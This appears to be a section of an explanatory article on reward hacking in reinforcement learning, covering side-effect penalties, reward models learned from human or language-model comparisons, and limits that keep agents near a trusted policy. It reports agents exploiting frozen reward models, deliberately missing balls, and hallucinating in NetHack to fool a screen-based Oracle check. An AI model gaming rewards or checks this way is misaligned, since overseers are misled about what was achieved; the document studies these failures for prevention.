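*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) tests attainable utility preservation (AUP), which measures side effects by what the agent could still achieve rather than by which cells have changed. The designer adds a second reward function, and the agent learns to estimate how much of this reward it could earn in the future. An action is penalized in proportion to how much it changes that amount compared with doing nothing. If the agent could earn 50 points after doing nothing, 49 after walking around a pattern and 20 after breaking it, then at a penalty weight of 1 the penalty is 1 for walking around the pattern and 30 for breaking it. The designer doesn't have to list the pattern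 as something to protect, but the second reward has to depend on something that the damage affects.

Earlier tests of AUP used randomly generated extra reward functions in a few small gridworlds, each with one possible side effect. In SafeLife, an agent would need an extreme amount of experience to estimate the value of such rewards, so the 2020 paper instead uses a single, more practical extra reward function.

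A designer who uses a general measure still has to say what matters. Ray and colleagues object to rules that allow only reversible actions, because such rules also forbid good irreversible actions. In Breakout, such a rule would forbid breaking the bricks. The penalty in SafeLife avoids this problem by exempting the cells that belong to the agent's goals. The designer no longer has to list every harm, but still has to specify every change the agent is meant to make.

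## Can a reward learned from people or models prevent it?

OpenAI suggested three ways to avoid rewards like the one that led a boat to circle for points in CoastRunners. An agent could imitate recordings of people, most of whom would try to finish the race. People could judge the agent's play, and a very small amount of feedback might have been enough to stop the circling. Or an agent could learn from many similar games what usually counts as success and apply that to a new game.

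OpenAI also warned that a reward carried over from other games could be wrong. If leaving the road brings only a small penalty in most racing games, an agent might learn to treat it as unimportant in a new setting where the consequences are more serious. And if a neural network computes the reward, it may give high values to strange situations that match no sensible goal. An agent trained to find high rewards will tend to find those situations, so the problem can affect any reward a network learns, including one learned from human feedback.

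### Can experts write a better reward by hand?

A simpler remedy would be to write the reward more carefully. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning an hour to write a reward for a small gridworld. The agent has to stay fed for as many of 200 steps as possible. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. The water is in another corner, and at each step the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty.

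Of the 30 participants, 53% submitted a reward whose best policy failed the task in at least one layout. Most of the rewards (83%) worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% worked when they were in opposite corners.

One participant gave 1 point per step for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. Under this reward, the best policy is to stay at the water and drink for ever. Suppose the food is nine steps away. A lucky agent walks there without getting thirsty, eats for ten steps and then walks back thirsty. It earns

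9 × 0.3 + 10 × 1 − 9 × 1 = 3.7 points

in 28 steps, or about 0.13 per step. Drinking earns about 0.3 per step.

Most participants (83%) chose reward values by judging how good each state was. Only 30% mentioned that the agent would add up the rewards over time. Almost all (97%) also added intermediate rewards, although the available algorithms could learn from a reward of 1 for every step without hunger.

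In separate experiments, Booth and colleagues found that a reward that works with one discount factor can fail with another. With one reward, agents spent roughly 87,000 to 102,000 training steps with their hunger satisfied at a discount factor of 0.8, but only 5,000 to 20,000 at 0.99.

The study covers a single task, and seven of the participants were undergraduates, so 53% is not a general failure rate for professional designers. But the task was far simpler than a boat race, and the participants knew exactly what they wanted the agent to do.

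### Learning a reward from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used human feedback to train agents in seven Atari games. The agent never receives the score. Instead, a person watches two clips of its play, each one to two seconds long, and chooses the better one or marks them as equal. A neural network called the reward model learns to assign rewards that explain these choices, and the agent trains on those rewards.

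Write R(A) for the sum of the model's rewards over clip A. The model's predicted probability that the person chooses A over B is

P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

If the two sums are 2 and 1, the model predicts a 73% chance that the person chooses A. Training adjusts the model to make the choices people made more probable. The error for each comparison is −log P, where P is the predicted probability of the person's choice, so the error here is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so a single mistaken answer has less influence.

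Adding a constant to the reward for every step does not change the formula's predictions if the clips have the same length, because it raises both sums equally. The formula therefore leaves this constant undetermined, but the constant can decide whether an agent prefers long or short episodes, as with the imaginary wolf that ran into boulders. Christiano and colleagues shifted the rewards to an average of zero and hid the ends of episodes from the agent, so it experienced one continuous game, in which such a constant makes no difference.

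Contractors compared 5,500 pairs of clips per game, taking three to five seconds for each pair. The researchers also trained the agent on the choices of a program that always picked the clip with the higher game score. In most games, human choices worked about as well as the program's or slightly worse. With the program's choices, the agent matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning in Pong and the shooting game Beam Rider, but not in Breakout or Space Invaders.

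In Enduro, the agent learned better from people's judgements than from the score. An agent that acts at random rarely overtakes another car, so it gets little information from the score. The contractors favoured clips in which the agent made progress towards overtaking, and this helped it learn. In another test, the researchers used about 1,300 comparisons to teach an agent to drive level with other cars, which the Enduro score does not reward.

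### Endless rallies in Pong

The reward model needs new comparisons as the agent improves. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them. It then played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

The DQN agent in Tennis also rallied until time ran out, but its reward still favoured winning points. In Pong, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, which Christiano and colleagues attribute to changes in the situations an agent encounters during training. A beginner loses most points, so early clips probably taught the model much more about losing than about winning.

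These tests used the program's choices, which always agreed with the score, so human error was not the cause. Even accurate comparisons can therefore produce a reward that an agent exploits if the comparisons cover too little of the game.

### Adding demonstrations

Imitation alone has worked poorly in Atari games. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations* cites an earlier finding that leading methods for inferring a reward from recorded play failed in these games, even when that play was nearly optimal. An agent that only imitates also can't be expected to play much better than the person it copies.

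Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, therefore combined recordings with comparisons. Their agent first imitated an expert game tester, then trained on a reward model that they updated with new comparisons, up to 6,800 per game. In most experiments a program made the comparisons from the game score, which allowed many more runs than human labelling would have.

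The table shows average scores for the recordings, for agents trained on the learned reward and for agents that used the same recordings but trained on the actual score:

| Game | Expert recordings | Learned reward | Actual score as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
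| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

Training on the learned reward beat training on the actual score only in Pong and Private Eye. This is still a good result, since the comparisons covered less than 1% of the agent's play. Recordings were essential in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where comparisons alone led to no progress. Adding comparisons improved on pure imitation in at least seven of the nine games.

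The poor result in Seaquest comes partly from hiding the ends of episodes. The agent never learned to bring its submarine up for air. The end of a game carried only a small penalty, and staying down gave the agent more time to shoot enemies.

Comparisons also give little information about the size of a reward. A person or program choosing between 100 points and 10 gives the same answer as when choosing between 11 and 10. As a result, the model undervalued rescuing divers compared with shooting enemies in Seaquest, much as clipping makes a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man worth no more than a pellet.

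### Exploiting a frozen reward model

To test the learned rewards, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the most successful run in each game, stopped updating it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game, even though the model was already fully trained, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The model's predicted reward kept rising while the game score collapsed, because the agents had found loopholes in the model.

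Ibarz and colleagues suggest that some reward models are exploitable because they give rewards at the wrong time. Suppose a model has learned that picking up a key is good, but gives the reward as soon as the character gets close. An agent could then earn more by repeatedly stepping towards the key and away than by taking it. The model would still seem accurate over a long stretch of ordinary play, because players who approach a key usually pick it up.

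Continued feedback can close such a loophole once the behaviour becomes common enough to appear in the clips. Training in these experiments ran for 500 rounds of 100,000 steps, averaging about 13 new comparisons per round. If an exploit fills 20% of the agent's play, about 32% of randomly chosen pairs contain one clip with the exploit and one without, which gives about four useful comparisons per round. If the exploit fills only 0.1% of play, such a pair appears about once in 40 rounds.

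The agent therefore has to exploit the reward model for a while before anyone can correct it. Ibarz and colleagues saw the game score drop temporarily while the model's reward rose, especially when some comparisons were wrong. They found persistent reward hacking only with frozen models and concluded that online feedback effectively prevents it in Atari games. Their experiments support this for the nine games they tested, as long as someone keeps judging the play.

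### When people reward the wrong thing

Some of the problems came from the human judges rather than the reward model. In Montezuma's Revenge, the judge marked down clips in which the character died, although the game score does not punish death. This understandable preference for safety made the agent passive, so it avoided the risks needed to progress.

In Pong and Breakout, the judges cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes gained by missing the ball on purpose. It lost a point in Pong or a life in Breakout, but the restart gave it an easy hit. The Road Runner agent made a similar trade when it died to repeat level 1.

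Judges also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in fruitless, repetitive behaviour, although they had expected the preference to help in games that are hard to explore. Similar preferences had helped in the Enduro experiment by Christiano and colleagues, so rewarding apparent progress can work in one game and cause circling in another.

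Human choices worked about as well as the program's in most games, clearly better only in Beam Rider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Judges made mistakes in 5% to 10% of comparisons. Such ordinary mistakes contributed to the worse result in Montezuma's Revenge, where wrong answers are especially damaging.

Designers can ask less of the judges by keeping a handwritten reward and learning only a correction. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, 2025) proposes learning a term from comparisons and adding it to the designers' reward. Changing the reward for just a few transitions between states may be enough. In CoastRunners, for example, a correction could cancel the points for targets in the lagoon and leave the others alone. The agent would no longer benefit from circling there, though the correction would not by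 itself reward it for finishing the race.

### A language model as the judge

Language models are trained on text about many games, so they could supply the "common sense" reward that OpenAI had in mind. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) used the language model Llama 2 to produce a reward for the dungeon game NetHack, which often prints a short message about what has just happened. Llama 2 compared pairs of these messages and chose the one that suggested more progress. The researchers then trained a reward model on these choices, as is done with human comparisons.

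An agent trained only on this reward scored higher in the game than one trained on the score itself, survived longer and killed more monsters. The agent trained on the score rushed down into the dungeon, where the monsters are more dangerous. One reason for the improvement may be that Llama 2 favoured messages such as one about a door opening, so the agent was rewarded for useful steps before they led to any points.

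The researchers also discouraged repetition by dividing this reward by a power of the number of times a message had already appeared in the episode. If the first appearance earns 1 point and the nth earns 1/n, seeing the same message 100 times earns about 5.2 points rather than 100. An agent therefore gains much less from circling, although its total still rises slowly.

In another task, the agent earned 50 points for standing next to the Oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations. Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent on the sum of this reward and the one from Llama 2, and it succeeded in about 30% of attempts, even though it almost never left the first level.

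The agent had learned to wait, sometimes for thousands of turns, until it met a monster called a yellow mold. It killed the mold and ate the corpse, which causes hallucinations. It then approached another monster without attacking it. Monsters change appearance when a character hallucinates, and the test software recorded a success if this one looked like the Oracle.

The agent exploited the software's own check for the Oracle, which used only what appeared on the screen, rather than fooling the language model. Dharna and colleagues also identify that check as the flaw, although they give the success rate as 40%. With the reward from Llama 2, the agent learned to survive long enough to find the trick, whereas an agent trained on the Oracle reward alone never found it. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", because each reward seemed harmless on its own.

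With a slightly reworded prompt for Llama 2 that meant nearly the same thing, the agent learned to go down the dungeon and find the real Oracle instead of using the trick. It is encouraging that the agent can learn the task honestly, but a designer could not have predicted the outcome by reading the prompt. A more direct fix is to not count a success while the character is hallucinating. Klissarov and colleagues also tested this, and their method still performed well, though with a lower success rate.

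The instructions given to the model can also reintroduce the original proxy. *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2024) includes a NetHack prompt that instructs the model to prefer agents that maximise the score. A model that followed this instruction perfectly would reproduce any fault in the score. Klissarov and colleagues used similar hints in their usual prompt, but their method also worked reasonably well without any information about the game.

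### Judging the picture

More recent systems use models that interpret images, so they do not depend on a game that prints messages. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent for three-dimensional virtual worlds. Google's model Gemini proposes tasks and scores the agent's attempts, and the agent then trains on those scored attempts. The researchers present this as an initial step towards an agent that improves itself in games for which nobody has written a reward. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) uses image-reading models to provide absolute and relative rewards in environments that include Minecraft, and warns that the models' biases could carry over to the agents.

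A person or model judging an agent can make mistakes that the agent learns to exploit. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) tested a model that watched an agent's attempts at an assembly task and decided whether it had succeeded. The model often reported success too early. During training, the agent's rewards rose, but it never completed the task. A game-playing agent could exploit the same kind of error, although this task was not a video game.

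Even a low error rate can be a problem. Suppose a judge wrongly labels one in 1,000 different screens a success. An agent that visits 10,000 different screens will find about ten of them. If the judge repeats its error whenever a screen recurs, the agent can keep returning there for more reward, and false successes may make up far more than 0.1% of the screens it visits.

Frequent checks by a large model also take a lot of computation. According to *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024), asking a language model about every observation in NetHack would require billions of calls. Training a small reward model on a sample of the large model's judgements takes much less computation, but the small model can make its own errors.

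### Staying close to a trusted policy

Designers can also limit how far an agent may depart from behaviour they already trust, because a reward is often a good guide to ordinary play and misleading only in situations that ordinary players rarely reach. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) used this idea in *Correlated Proxies* to define reward hacking and develop a method for preventing it.

One definition of reward hacking starts with a trusted policy, such as one that imitates typical human driving. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward when that policy plays. Reward hacking occurs if an agent that optimises the proxy gets a lower true reward than the trusted policy. This definition is less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues, which counts a proxy as hackable if it ranks any two policies in the wrong order.

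The method subtracts a penalty for unusual behaviour. Write J for a policy's average proxy reward per step, with later steps discounted. The agent maximises

J − λ√χ²

where χ² (chi-squared) measures how much the agent's play differs from that of the trusted policy. To calculate it, one takes each combination of situation and action and divides how often the agent produces it by how often the trusted policy does. The average of this ratio over the agent's own play, minus 1, is χ². If the agent always does something that the trusted policy does 1% of the time, χ² is 1/0.01 − 1 = 99.

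The weight of the penalty is

λ = σ√(1 − r²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the trusted policy and r is its correlation with the true reward. The better the proxy, the smaller the penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if a policy beats the trusted one even after this penalty, it also has a higher true reward.

For example, suppose a boat in a race can do one of three things at each step: race fast for 2 points and 2 metres of progress, race slowly for 1 point and 1 metre, or circle for 3 points and no progress. The trusted policy circles 1% of the time and divides the rest equally between fast and slow racing. This gives r ≈ 0.83, σ ≈ 0.52 and λ ≈ 0.29.

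| Policy | Points per step | Metres per step | √χ² | Points after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | 1.52 | 1.49 | 0 | 1.52 |
| Always race fast | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.01 | 1.71 |
| Race fast, circle 5% of the time | 2.05 | 1.90 | 1.04 | 1.75 |
| Always circle | 3.00 | 0 | 9.95 | 0.16 |

The agent would always circle without the penalty. With it, the best policy races fast but still circles about 5% of the time, and it makes much more progress than the trusted policy.

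Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method on the traffic, pandemic and insulin simulations that Pan and colleagues had used, as well as on a chatbot and a gridworld about watering tomatoes, where the agent can stand in a sprinkler that makes all the tomatoes look watered. None of these is a commercial video game. The table shows the median true reward in four of the tests, where higher is better. The usual limit depends only on how two policies' actions differ in the same situation, while the χ² limit also depends on which situations they reach.

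| Test | Trusted policy | Proxy without a limit | Usual limit on actions | χ² limit | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In every case, training on the proxy alone did much worse than the trusted policy, and the χ² limit did better. Limiting actions may not be enough. In the insulin test, giving slightly less insulin at each step looks like a small change, but over time it can push the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

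These results probably show the method at its best, because the table uses the most successful penalty weight for each kind of limit, and finding that weight required measuring the true reward. A designer who doesn't know the true reward can't calculate r either, and would have to estimate r or choose a weight cautiously.

The limit can also block good strategies that are unexpected. In Breakout, digging a tunnel through the bricks carries a large penalty if the trusted policy almost never does it, just as circling does in the boat race. If the trusted policy never tunnels, χ² becomes infinite and the agent cannot use the strategy.
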